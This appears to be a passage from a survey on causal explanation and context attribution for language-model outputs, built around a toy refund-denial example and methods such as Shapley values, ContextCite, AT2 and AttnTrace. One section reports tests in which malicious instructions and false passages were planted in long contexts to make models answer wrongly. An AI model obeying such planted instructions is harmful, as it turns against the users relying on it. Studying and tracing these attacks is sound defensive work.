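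To suppress the day count, we have to imagine a neutral opening while the rule is in the prompt, which the toy model never produces. The same situation looked abnormal under the deterministic definition. We can avoid it here because Fenton-Glynn allows W to take values it didn't actually have. We can delete the rule from both prompts, then compare a prompt that has only the note with one that has neither the note nor the rule. The chances are again 0.45 and 0, and the shop could really send both prompts.

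The rule affects the verdict only through the day count. If the day count belongs to W, we hold it fixed, and the rule makes no difference. If it belongs to Z, we have to set it to its actual value, meaning the reply didn't count the days. The chance of a denial is then 0.45 both with the rule and in the baseline without it. If we delete the note from both sides, both chances are 0. No choice of groups and values makes the rule pass the test, so it is not an actual cause of the denial.

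Whether the rule passes depends on having a separate variable for the day count. Suppose instead that a single variable records whether the opening was the policy, the day count or something neutral. With the note in place, the rule raises the chance from 0.45 to 0.53. Filling in the actual opening gives 0.5, which is still above 0.45, so the rule now passes. The problem is that specifying that the output opened with the policy rules out the day count, which removes the rule's contribution, but also makes the quotation certain, which more than makes up for the loss.

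The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes a similar case, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time and only Suzy's rock hits. Billy's throw raised the chance of the bottle shattering from 50 to 95 per cent, so it counts as a cause in a model whose only variables are the two throws and the shattering. It no longer counts as a cause when the model also includes variables for whose rock hit, because a throw that misses gives the bottle no more chance of breaking than no throw at all.

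Fenton-Glynn's *Probabilistic Actual Causation* lists conditions for a suitable model. Its probabilities must be the true ones, it must represent only possibilities worth taking seriously, and adding variables must not overturn a finding that something is a cause. These conditions count clearly against the three-variable model of the rocks. They are less decisive about the single opening variable, because the better model replaces that variable rather than just adding others. The paper also forbids variables whose values are logically related. This rules out two variables for how a reply opens, since a reply has only one opening, but allows one variable for whether the reply quotes the policy and another for whether it counts the days, anywhere before the verdict.

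The definition also needs a contrast. In Fenton-Glynn's example, a patient recovers with probability 0.1 after no medicine, 0.9 after one dose and 0.5 after two. The doctor gives two doses and the patient recovers. Two doses rather than none caused the recovery, but the patient recovered despite getting two doses rather than one. Under the unmodified definition, the two doses are simply a cause, because some alternative would have made recovery less likely. The modified version requires a named alternative for which the inequality holds. The policy quotation likewise counts as a cause of the denial only in contrast to a neutral opening.

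### Processes that fizzle out

In the assassins example, Sonny's shot cut off Turk's attempt. A chance process can also stop without any interference. Suppose both bosses give their orders, but Sonny and Turk both happen not to shoot, and the police chief dies of an unrelated heart attack. Philosophers say that both processes fizzled. Neither order caused the death, although orders like these raise the chance of one.

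Fenton-Glynn uses fizzling to argue against a rival account in Twardy and Korb's *Actual Causation by Probabilistic Active Paths* (2011). Both accounts test whether a process is complete by resetting the steps between the cause and the event. Fenton-Glynn resets each step to the value it actually had. Twardy and Korb use a "soft" intervention, which resets a step to the probability distribution it would have had given the cause. They require that this leave the chance of the event unchanged.

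In the heart attack case, Sonny didn't shoot. If we hold that fact fixed, Corleone's order no longer raises the chance of death, so it correctly doesn't count as a cause under Fenton-Glynn's definition. The soft intervention instead sets the chance of Sonny's shooting to 0.9, its existing value, so the order still raises the chance of death and wrongly counts as relevant to the heart attack.

The opposite error occurs if Sonny happens not to shoot and Turk then shoots and kills the chief. Barzini's order is plainly a cause. If we hold fixed that Sonny didn't shoot, the chance of death given the order is 0.81. But the soft intervention sets Turk's chance of shooting to 0.09, its value before anyone knew what Sonny would do, which lowers the chance of death to 0.081. The order therefore counts as irrelevant on Twardy and Korb's account. The account is meant to capture causal relevance, which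 is broader than actual causation and so ought to include this order. Twardy, Korb and colleagues had already conceded in an earlier version, *Token causation by probabilistic active paths* (2005), that some counterexamples remained.

The refund example has a run like the one in which Turk shoots. With the same prompt, the first draw gives a day count instead of a policy quotation, and the assistant denies the refund. About 15 per cent of denials happen this way. Under Fenton-Glynn's definition, the rule is now a cause and the note is not, which reverses the earlier result. The rule is a cause because, with no policy quotation, the chance of a denial is 0.8 with the rule and 0 without it, and the day count did occur. The note is not, since it works through the quotation, which never appeared.

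Two customers with identical messages and prompts could thus receive the same denial for different reasons. Telling their cases apart requires examining what the model wrote between the prompt and the verdict.

### Scoring causes by sampling

Fenton-Glynn's definition gives a yes-or-no answer, and applying it requires searching for a suitable division of the variables. Some researchers have proposed scores that software can estimate by sampling. Merck and Kleinberg's *Causal Explanation Under Indeterminism* (2016) presents an algorithm that calculates how strong the causes of a particular event are. They report that it finds the correct relationships in chains, common causes and backup causes, and in a simulation of type 1 diabetes, where it explains episodes of high blood sugar.

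*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent proposal. Its running example is a bank that checks men's credit scores and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. Changing only her credit score wouldn't have helped, and neither would changing only her gender, because the bank would then have checked her credit. But the bank never checked her credit, so her gender was the cause. We can show this by changing her gender while holding fixed that she didn't fail a credit check.

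Probabilistic causal impact scores a candidate cause by whether the outcome would have persisted if the candidate had stayed as it was, and whether it would have changed if the candidate had been different. The score is an average over many tests, each holding a different set of other facts at their actual values. Halpern's definition instead requires that the outcome depend on the candidate in at least one such test. Averaging lets a computer draw sets at random rather than try them all, and it gives less weight to causes that worked only through a fluke.

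The scores agreed with the all-or-nothing theory on ten checks, which covered preemption, overdetermination, and other patterns. Urbaniak and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a candidate's score is positive exactly when it is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. The main risk, which they acknowledge, is that uninformative sets can outweigh the one that matters.

In the refund example, a cruder average than theirs shows the risk. With the day count suppressed, the note raises the chance of a denial by 0.45 and the rule doesn't change it. With nothing held fixed, the note lowers the chance by 0.27 and the rule raises it by 0.08. If both situations get equal weight, the note scores 0.09 and the rule 0.04, which is the right order. But if the situation with the day count suppressed gets less than about 44 per cent of the weight, the rule scores higher. The analyst has to choose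 the weight, because nothing in the model or the run determines it.

Such scores also require a causal model that can simulate interventions. This requirement is hard to meet in many applications, but a language model that anyone can rerun on edited text meets much of it.

### Counting the noise among the circumstances

All of these accounts treat the draw as a chance event. The alternative is to treat the recorded sampler noise as another circumstance, like the wording of the prompt, and apply the deterministic definition.

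Lewis discusses the objection that an event that raises the chance of another is only probably its cause. Suppose the second event had an 88 per cent chance of happening given the first, and would have had a 3 per cent chance without it. According to the objection, the second event most likely wouldn't have happened without the first, but there is a 3 per cent chance that it would have happened anyway, so the first event is only probably a cause.

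Lewis replies that the objection assumes a hidden fact about which kind of case it is. If the event happened by genuine chance, there is no such fact, because the laws of nature and all of history up to that moment determine only the probabilities, in both the actual and the imagined situation. But he accepts the objection for what he calls "counterfeit chance", where details too small to discover in advance determine the outcome. Those details carry over to the imagined situation and determine whether the event would still have happened there.

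A language model's sampler usually runs on what Lewis calls counterfeit chance. Its choices look random, but they are determined by details that a server can log, namely the random number generator's state and the numbers it produces. By Lewis's reasoning, there is then a fact about whether the assistant would have denied this refund without the note, and the deterministic theory of causation applies.

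The two strategies agree about the refund run. With the draws fixed and separate variables for the quotation and the day count, the note caused the denial and the rule was a backup. The strategies disagree about weak influences. Suppose an instruction in the prompt to be brief raises the chance of a denial after a policy quotation from 0.48 to 0.5. Under Fenton-Glynn's definition, the instruction is a cause of every denial that follows a quotation. If the sampler assigns denials to the lower end of the interval, replaying those runs with the same draws but without the instruction changes the outcome only when the draw fell between 0.48 and 0.5, which is true of 4 per cent of those denials.

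The best argument for using the noise is that it gives a definite answer about the run the customer is asking about. It also avoids having to decide how much something must raise the chance of an output to count as a cause, and it can use existing algorithms for finding causes in deterministic models.

Anyone who can send an edited prompt to the model can estimate chances without a log or any knowledge of the sampler. The order of the vocabulary also does not affect chances, though it can change the result of a replay.

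A sampler's probabilities may be objective even if the sampler is deterministic underneath. Fenton-Glynn's shorter paper uses radioactive atoms so that its probabilities are beyond dispute, but he finds it plausible that the probabilities of many higher-level sciences are objective too. A sampler's probabilities are a good candidate because its designers built it to produce tokens at exactly those rates.

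Replay also finds causes that few people would care about. Lewis describes a job reference that gets one person hired and sends another to a different town, where that person marries and has descendants, who eventually die. The reference is a cause of those deaths, but nobody would call the person who wrote it a killer. Lewis attributes this to the chain being sensitive, meaning that small changes in the circumstances would have broken it. In a replay, an extra word in the greeting gives every later token a different random number, so the verdict may depend on the greeting through a chain as fragile as the one from the job reference. An investigator with a full log should therefore also estimate the chance of the verdict under fresh random draws, with and without the greeting. If the two chances are the same, the greeting mattered only because it changed which random number each later token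 received.

### Routes in a transformer

Once Turk went home without firing, Barzini's order could no longer have any effect. Text in a prompt doesn't lose its influence this way. In a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models, every earlier token can affect every later one, so the rule can still affect the verdict after the quotation.

Suppose that after the reply quotes the policy, a denial has a probability of 0.5 with the rule in the context and 0.48 without it. The rule then raises the probability of a denial even when we hold fixed that the reply quoted the policy and didn't count the days, so by Fenton-Glynn's definition the rule is an actual cause after all. By the same definition, any other part of the prompt, even a comma, is an actual cause if it raises the probability in the sixth decimal place.

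Being "on the route" therefore has to be a matter of degree. Lewis's requirement of a large factor would exclude the rule here, because 0.5 is only 1.04 times 0.48, but he doesn't say how large the factor must be. Reporting the size of each effect seems better. With the quotation and the absence of a day count held fixed, the rule adds 0.02 to the chance of a denial. With the day count suppressed, the note adds about 0.45.

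The rule could also affect the reply through the quotation. A shop's refund policy probably includes its time limit, so a reply that quotes the policy would repeat the rule. The toy example treats all quotations alike, but in a real case an investigator would have to check whether the model would have quoted something different without the rule, and whether that different quotation would have made a denial less likely. If both are true, the rule, like the note, contributed to the denial through the quotation, and its share of the responsibility could be large.

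### Seven tests

No analysis of actual causation fits everyone's judgements about every case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry points out, and it isn't clear that those judgements are consistent. The accounts still agree on enough to yield seven tests for any method that offers to explain a completion:

1. **Actuality:** the cause and the output event must both have occurred in the run in question, as Halpern and Pearl require and Fenton-Glynn repeats for chance events.
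2. **Contrast:** the explanation must name what the cause and the output event are being compared with, following Schaffer's and Hitchcock's work on contrastive causation.
3. **Redundancy:** the method must be able to find a cause even when a backup or a second cause would have produced the same output event, which is the lesson of the preemption cases that Lewis and Halpern and Pearl set out to solve.
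4. **Route:** the influence must have run through steps that actually occurred, which Fenton-Glynn tests by filling in their actual values.
5. **Minimality:** the stated cause must contain nothing that the output event didn't need, as the last condition of Halpern and Pearl's definition demands.
6. **Stated chance:** the explanation must give the true probability of the output event with the cause and without it, a demand that combines Railton's account of chance explanations with Lewis's comparison of chances.
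7. **Plausible alternative:** the situation without the cause must be one that could seriously have arisen, a condition that Fenton-Glynn takes over from Hitchcock.

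## Attributing a completion to parts of its context

The prompt in the refund example has only two candidate causes, the manager's note and the 30-day rule. A real prompt can hold hundreds of sentences, many from automatically retrieved documents, and nobody knows in advance which ones mattered. Attribution methods score each part of the context, called a source, by how much it contributed to a given completion. A source can be a token, a sentence or a whole document.

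*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which identifies the sources that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support it. Explaining a completion requires contributive attribution. The two can give different results. If a model misreads a document and writes something false, the document caused the statement but doesn't support it. A document can also support a statement that the model would have written anyway from what it learned in training.

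### Scoring the text already written

Most contributive methods keep the completion fixed, change the context, and compute the probability the network now assigns to that completion. They don't measure what the model would have written instead. Because the text already exists, one pass through the network gives the probability of every token in it, whereas estimating the rate of denials to within about two percentage points would take roughly 600 sampled replies.

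The drawback is that the score depends on the reply's exact wording. Suppose a line in the prompt asks for short replies. With the line, the model writes a certain curt denial with probability 0.4 and a certain polite one with probability 0.1. Without it, the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.46. If the model wrote the curt denial, deleting the line makes that text ten times less probable, although the probability of a denial stays at 0.5. The problem is worse for longer replies. If a deletion makes each of 200 tokens 1 per cent less probable, the whole text becomes about 7.5 times less probable.

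Cohen-Wang and colleagues usually score one sentence of the reply at a time, holding the earlier sentences fixed. This hides any influence the context had through those earlier sentences. In their example, a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The context gives the birth year, but the method may find no source for the second sentence, because the first already supplies the year.

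In the refund example, scoring a different target completely changes the attribution. The table gives the probability of three targets in each context.

| Target | M and R | R only | M only | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a denial after any opening | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0 |
| the written reply: policy quotation, then denial | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| the denial, with the quotation already in place | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

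Scoring the written reply gives the manager's note a high score and the rule a score of zero, which agrees with Fenton-Glynn's definition. The agreement is partly luck, because the note scores highly only because the reply contains the quotation. It would score just as highly if every opening led to a denial half the time, in which case the quotation would make no difference to whether the reply was a denial.

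### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as each input number changes slightly. For a language model, the inputs are the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, and the output is the probability of the generated text or the logarithm of that probability. A gradient only describes the effect of very small changes to the actual input. If a passage has made the answer almost certain, changing the passage's embeddings slightly may barely affect the probability, so the gradient can be close to zero even when the answer depends heavily on the passage.

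Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, add up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline x′, such as embeddings of all zeros, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In practice, the software computes the gradient at a few dozen points on the path, averages the results and multiplies by the distance travelled. The scores of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

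To apply this to the refund example, let m and r run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The function

F(m, r) = 0.45m + 0.80r − 0.72mr

gives the right probability of a denial in all four contexts. With both items present, the ordinary gradient is −0.27 for the note and 0.08 for the rule. Integrated gradients give 0.45 − 0.36 = 0.09 for the note and 0.80 − 0.36 = 0.44 for the rule, which add up to 0.53. The note's score turns positive because the first part of the path runs through contexts where the rule is still faint, and there the note makes denials more likely.

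However, no prompt contains a half-present note. The vector halfway between a word's embedding and zero need not correspond to any word, and the network may never have received a similar input in training.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Leave-one-out removes each source in turn and records the fall in the probability of the output O:

sᵢ = P(O | all sources) − P(O | all sources except i)

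This takes n extra passes through the network for n sources. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation by using smaller models as stand-ins, among other shortcuts, but smaller stand-ins give less faithful scores.

Suppose documents A and B both state a shop's opening hours, and the model gives the right hours with probability 0.9 if it has at least one of them and 0.1 if it has neither. Removing either document alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, although the answer came from them.

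Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the gains of a cooperative game, avoid this by testing each source in the company of every possible set of the others:

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the probability of the output when the context holds only the sources in S. Equivalently, the score of source i is the average increase in that probability when i is added, taken over all orders of adding the sources. With two documents, A and B, there are two orders. A raises the probability by 0.8 if it is added first and by nothing if it is added second, so A scores 0.4, and so does B.

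A third answer, from Halpern's definition of an actual cause, is that the two documents together are a cause but neither is one alone, as with the lightning and the match.

If the network used only document A, then document B was a backup, and a causal model with a variable for which document the network used would make A the cause. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that no removal experiment can detect this. Removing one copy of the fact tests whether that copy was necessary, and removing every copy tests whether the answer depended on the fact, but neither shows which copy the network used.

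Repeated facts are common in real documents. Yuan and colleagues examined questions about long PDFs and found that 19.5 per cent of their main test sample needed a fact that also appeared outside the source listed by the benchmark, often because a sentence restated a value from a chart. They then took questions with such copies that four models had answered correctly, and masked either the listed source or every known copy. GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 94 per cent of its questions correctly with the listed source masked, and 53 per cent with every known copy masked. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller open model, the figures were 86 and 31 per cent. Each model contributed only 25 to 32 questions, so the percentages are rough, but the gap was large for all four. The answers that were still correct with every known copy masked may have come from training, guessing or copies that the annotators missed.

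Leave-one-out easily detects the opposite case, where the answer depends on two passages together. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has to combine "Alice is taller than Bob" with "Bob is taller than Charlie". Removing either sentence leaves the model without enough information to answer. The table compares this with the case of two copies, assuming for simplicity that the output is certain when the model has enough information and impossible otherwise.

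| Method | Both passages needed | Either passage enough |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Each passage as the only context | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Halpern's definition | each is a cause | only the pair is a cause |

Shapley values are the same in both cases, as are the scores from any other method whose scores add up to the total effect and are equal for interchangeable passages. Deleting one passage is enough to change the output in the first case but not in the second, so someone who wants to change the output needs to know which case applies.

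In the refund example, if the target is a denial after any opening, leave-one-out gives −0.27 for the note and 0.08 for the rule, the same as the ordinary gradient. Shapley values are 0.09 for the note and 0.44 for the rule, the same as integrated gradients. If the target is the written reply, leave-one-out and Shapley values both give 0.45 for the note and 0 for the rule.

Computing exact Shapley values requires a probability for each of the 2ⁿ possible contexts. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore limits exact computation to small numbers of documents, and notes that documents retrieved for one query tend to overlap in content. For longer contexts, researchers estimate the values from a sample of random orders. *MaxShapley* (2025) divides credit among the sources of a search engine's answer using scores that take less computation,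 and evaluates them against full Shapley values. Agreement with full Shapley values shows that the approximation is good, but Shapley values themselves can't distinguish a necessary passage from a redundant one.

### Fitting a linear model to random removals

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, replaces the network with a simple formula that predicts the effect of removals. It works as follows:

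1. Draw a random list of sources to keep, including each with probability ½.
2. Delete the rest from the context and compute the probability p of the written statement.
3. Convert p to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear formula better.
4. Repeat. In the researchers' experiments, 32 trials were enough.
5. Find the weights w and constant b that minimise Σⱼ (yⱼ − b − Σᵢ wᵢvᵢⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|, where yⱼ is the converted probability in trial j, and vᵢⱼ is 1 if trial j kept source i and 0 if not.

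The weights are the attribution scores. The last term, the LASSO penalty, pushes most of them to exactly zero. This is reasonable if a statement depends on only a few sources, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found to be typical. The penalty also reduces the number of trials needed, which grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources. In one example, 32 trials gave an accurate formula for a context of 98 sentences. The same trials can be reused for every other statement in the reply.

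In tests on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, removing ContextCite's top-ranked sources lowered the statement's probability at least as much as removing those picked by attention, gradients, text similarity or leave-one-out. When the researchers planted malicious instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95 per cent of the time.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that the linear formula fails when many sources repeat the same information. In the opening-hours example, suppose five documents state the hours. Each document makes a difference only when the other four are deleted, which happens in one trial in 16, so with many trials and no penalty its weight on the probability scale is 0.8/16 = 0.05. Its Shapley value is 0.8/5 = 0.16. Only one trial in 32 deletes all five, so the answer may never fail in a run of 32 trials, and the documents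 may then appear to have had no influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend setting some trials aside to check the formula's predictions, but with so few trials this check could miss the same failure.

The conversion in step 3 fails for the refund example because the logarithm of zero is infinite. Fitting the probabilities of a denial directly gives weights of 0.09 for the note and 0.44 for the rule. The formula misses the true probability by 0.18 in all four contexts because it can't represent how the note mostly cancels the rule's effect. Representing that requires the interaction term, −0.72mr, from the function above.

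*SPEX* (2025) finds interactions in inputs with up to about 1,000 parts and reproduces the model's outputs up to 20 per cent more faithfully than scores for single sources do. But it can need around 20,000 passes through the network for an input with 100 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this roughly tenfold by using the fact that when a combination of parts matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. It trains a set of small decision trees to predict the network's output from which parts are kept, then reads the interactions off the trees. Across four datasets, its predictions were about 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than those of a sparse linear formula. For a context of 100 sentences, the tests used between about 1,300 and 5,300 masked versions, whereas 32 were enough for ContextCite.

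### Prompts with holes in them

All these methods depend on how the model responds to damaged text. ContextCite's random trials delete half the sources on average, so most of its evidence comes from prompts that people would be unlikely to send. Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Removing the second sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie. In the refund case, removing the 30-day rule might leave the line "Exceptions need a supervisor's approval", and the model would have to guess what the exceptions are to.

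Researchers have tried several ways of removing text. ContextCite deletes it, ProxySPEX replaces it with a mask token, and a later method, AT2, leaves it in place but stops the network from attending to it. Each method gives the network a different kind of unusual input, so their scores may differ. If only a few sentences are suspect, the investigator can use a more natural input by writing a version of the prompt that the shop could really have used, such as one with a 60-day limit, and comparing the results. The investigator then also has to say exactly which change is being tested, which matters because removing a time limit and doubling it are different changes, and the customer may care about only one of them.

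### Attribution in long contexts

A context of 18,000 words contains about 180 passages of 100 words each, and testing them one by one or in random combinations takes minutes. Wang, Zou and colleagues speed this up by searching in groups. To find the five passages that contributed most to an output, their method splits the context into eight groups, scores each group with a standard method such as Shapley values, and keeps the five with the highest scores. It then halves those groups and repeats the scoring and selection until every group is a single passage. The method also measures a group's contribution when groups are added in different orders and averages only the highest fifth of the results, because a passage such as "Bob is taller than Charlie" contributes nothing until another passage it must be combined with is present.

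The search provably finds the responsible passages if the output requires all of them or if any one of them is enough. The refund example meets neither condition, because the rule makes a denial possible without the note, and adding the note makes a denial less likely.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that avoids most of the removals. A transformer's layers contain attention heads, components that assign a weight to each earlier token when the network processes a new one. Averaging these weights predicts the effect of removals well for some models and badly for others. AT2 instead learns how much each head should count, using 32 random removals on each of 2,000 training examples, or about 64,000 passes in all. Scoring a new completion then takes less than half the time of a single pass. In tests with 400 examples per dataset,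 AT2 did about as well as fitting a separate linear formula to each example with many removals. AT2 can also attribute an answer to the reasoning text the model wrote before it.

Repeated information is a problem for attention too. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) shows that when several passages would each lead to the same output, attention spreads across them and none stands out. The method averages results over 30 random samples, each containing 40 per cent of the passages, so that copies appear together less often. Within each passage, it counts only the five tokens that receive the most attention.

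They compared the methods by planting text that makes a model give a wrong answer. In one test, they inserted a malicious instruction five times into documents averaging 11,000 words. In another, they added five false passages to a database from which the system retrieved 50 passages per question. They then used each method to pick the five passages most responsible for the wrong answer. The table shows the share of picked passages that were planted and the seconds each method took per answer, using Llama 3.1 8B.

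| Method | Planted instructions: correct | Seconds | False passages: correct | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.06 | 8.8 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Asking the model to cite | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.68 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.75 | 145.5 |
| ContextCite (500 removals) | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| Each passage as the only context | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
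| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

Leave-one-out did badly because four copies remained whenever it removed one. Using each passage as the only context did very well on the planted instructions, with about a hundredth of TracLLM's computation, because each copy was enough by itself. The test therefore favours methods that detect sufficient causes. When the researchers planted two texts that worked only together, TracLLM still found 98 per cent of the planted instructions and 91 per cent of the false passages, and AttnTrace found 98 and 99 per cent.

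With planted text, the right attribution is known, but the text is unusually easy to find because only the planted instruction mentions the query and specifies the answer. These tests include nothing like "quote the policy first", a line that is much harder to identify because it affects the verdict only through the opening and makes a denial less likely on average.

AttnTrace also works on models whose attention weights are unavailable. It feeds their outputs to Llama 3.1 8B and uses Llama's attention weights instead. With GPT-5, the planted instructions succeeded in 60 per cent of cases, and in none after the researchers deleted the five passages AttnTrace had identified. This is strong evidence that the deleted passages included the cause. But because the scores are based on Llama's attention, they can't be used to identify anything specific to GPT-5 or to one of its runs. The test runs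 used greedy decoding or a temperature close to zero, though in a further experiment temperature had little effect on the accuracy of the attribution.

### Impossibility results

Completeness is attractive because the scores account for the whole output, but it also limits what we can learn from them. Suppose a model's only input is the number of days, and it denies refunds with probability 0.1 on day 0 and 0.9 on day 40. With day 0 as the baseline, any complete method must give the number of days a score of 0.8, whether the probability jumps at day 30 or at day 39.5. A customer therefore can't learn from the score whether returning the item a day earlier would have helped. It would have made no difference if the jump was at day 30, but would have reversed the likely outcome if the jump was at day 39.5.

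Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim proved in 2022 that this problem is general. Their theorems concern methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves near the actual input. This includes inferring whether a small change to a feature would alter the output, or whether the model relies on a feature it should ignore.

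One reply is to use a method only for the question it answers. Integrated gradients and Shapley values compare the actual input with a baseline, so the theorems don't stop them from dividing the difference in output between a full context and an empty one among the parts of the context. But the customer rarely wants to know what happens when a part is removed along with everything else.

Another option is to drop the assumptions. Neither leave-one-out scores nor ContextCite's penalised weights have to add up to the total, so the theorems don't apply to them. That doesn't make them reliable, as the opening-hours example shows, but a reader can test ContextCite's formula on new removals and discard it if it predicts badly.

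Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model on the inputs needed to resolve it. This is good advice for language models because prompts are easy to edit. Attribution can then help choose which few of several hundred sentences to edit, and the resulting changes in output provide the evidence.

### Computing Halpern–Pearl causes of a prediction

Attribution scores can't express, for example, that two documents together are a cause but neither is a cause alone. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) instead applies Halpern's definition directly to a neural network. It combines the network with a structural causal model of its inputs, so that changing one input also changes those that depend on it.

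In their example, a network rates a loan applicant's risk of default at 0.66, and the bank treats 0.5 or more as high risk. The applicant has a high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. Setting high expenses to "no" lowers the rating to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause. Setting negative cashflow to "no" leaves the rating high, because the equations then produce unsecured exposure for this applicant. But if we also hold unsecured exposure at its actual value, "no", the rating falls below 0.5, so negative cashflow is a cause as well.

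Checking every candidate cause with every set of facts to hold fixed takes on the order of 3ⁿ steps for n variables. The algorithm instead handles many combinations at once. For each candidate cause, it leaves some of the other variables undecided and computes the lowest and highest output the network could produce. If the whole range is high risk, none of those combinations can show that the candidate is a cause, and the algorithm discards them together. If the whole range is low risk, the candidate is a cause. Otherwise, the algorithm decides one more variable and tries again. Strobel and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds all the minimal causes.

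Within three minutes per case, it completed every test with up to 28 variables, while trying all the combinations stopped working beyond 20. Of the completed cases, 69 per cent had more than one minimal cause, so a tool that reports only one would often omit others.

They also applied it to a network that flags households for review in a US food-assistance programme. When they treated the inputs as independent, the median number of causes per household rose from 23 to 50, and 15 per cent of the reported causes were spurious under their causal model. Attribution methods that delete sentences independently make the same assumption. In a prompt, a shop's policy and its 30-day rule may well have come from the same document, and a context with one but not the other may never occur.

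The method isn't ready for language models. It needs binary inputs, a known causal model of those inputs, and a network small enough for the bounds to be useful. The largest networks tested had about 8,000 hidden units. The method also explains a number that the network computes, not the token that was sampled. In the refund example, if the event is "the probability of a denial is at least 0.5", the rule is the only cause. The method of Goethals and colleagues gave the same answer for that threshold. To identify the note as the cause of this denial, we would also need variables in the causal model for the text that comes before the verdict in the reply.

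### Attribution on the seven tests

The table shows how the main methods do on the seven tests, based on their designers' descriptions. For the first three columns, the target is the written completion.

| Test | Leave-one-out | Shapley values, integrated gradients | ContextCite | Halpern–Pearl search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuality | yes | yes | yes | yes, for a prediction |
| Contrast | partly | partly | partly | yes |
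| Redundancy | no | partly | weak with many copies | yes |
| Route | no | no | no | only through modelled steps |
| Minimality | no | no | partly | yes |
| Stated chance | for the exact text | no | no | no |
| Plausible alternative | sometimes | rarely | rarely | if the input model is right |

The attribution methods' comparison is clear for the input, where each source is compared with its absence or with a baseline. It is weaker for the output because the methods compare the written text with every other possible text, so a grant and a reworded denial count equally as alternatives to the original denial. Sampling replies to the edited prompt and classifying them as grants or denials would fix this, but it would require many more runs.

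Leave-one-out scores are the closest to probabilities, because the method computes the probability of the text with and without one source. Shapley values and ContextCite's weights are calculated from many contexts, most of which never occurred, by averaging and fitting respectively. A score of 0.09 for the note therefore doesn't correspond to a comparison between any two prompts the shop might send. AT2 and AttnTrace rank sources using attention, and measuring the sources' effects requires further experiments.

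Minimality requires a cut-off between sources that matter and those that don't. ContextCite's penalty provides one by setting small weights to zero, but the cut-off depends on λ, which the analyst or the software chooses.

These methods can't show how the context led to the completion, whatever their settings. They change the context and measure the resulting probability of the completion, which doesn't show whether the note led to the quotation and the quotation to the denial, or whether each had a separate origin in the prompt. Finding out requires keeping the prompt fixed and changing the reply partway through.

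## Resampling the completion from points along its own text

An investigator can measure how the policy quotation changed the customer's chance of a denial. The model is given the prompt and the reply up to just before the quotation, and it writes the rest many times with new random draws. The investigator then repeats this with the quotation included. A classifier labels each continuation as a denial or a grant, and the quotation's effect is the difference between the two denial rates.

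The text before the cut is what the model originally wrote, and the rest is sampled again to show what it could have written instead. Moving the cut along the reply shows how the probability of the output event changed as the model wrote. In the refund run, the probability of a denial was 0.53 before the opening, 0.5 after the quotation and 1 after the verdict.

Resampling from a shared starting text is more reliable than comparing finished replies to different customers. Suppose replies that mention the warehouse usually end in a denial. The mention may have led to the denials, or something in those customers' messages may have led to both. When all the continuations start from the same text, their next sentences differ only because of the random draws, so comparing continuations that begin differently amounts to a randomised experiment.

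### Scoring a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used resampling to score each sentence of a model's reasoning by its effect on the final answer. For a sentence S, the procedure is:

1. Generate 100 continuations from just before S. Each begins with a replacement sentence T.
2. Discard those in which T means much the same as S.
3. Generate 100 continuations from just after S.
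4. Compare the final answers with and without S, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

In symbols,

importance(S) = Σₐ p′(a) log( p′(a) / p(a) )

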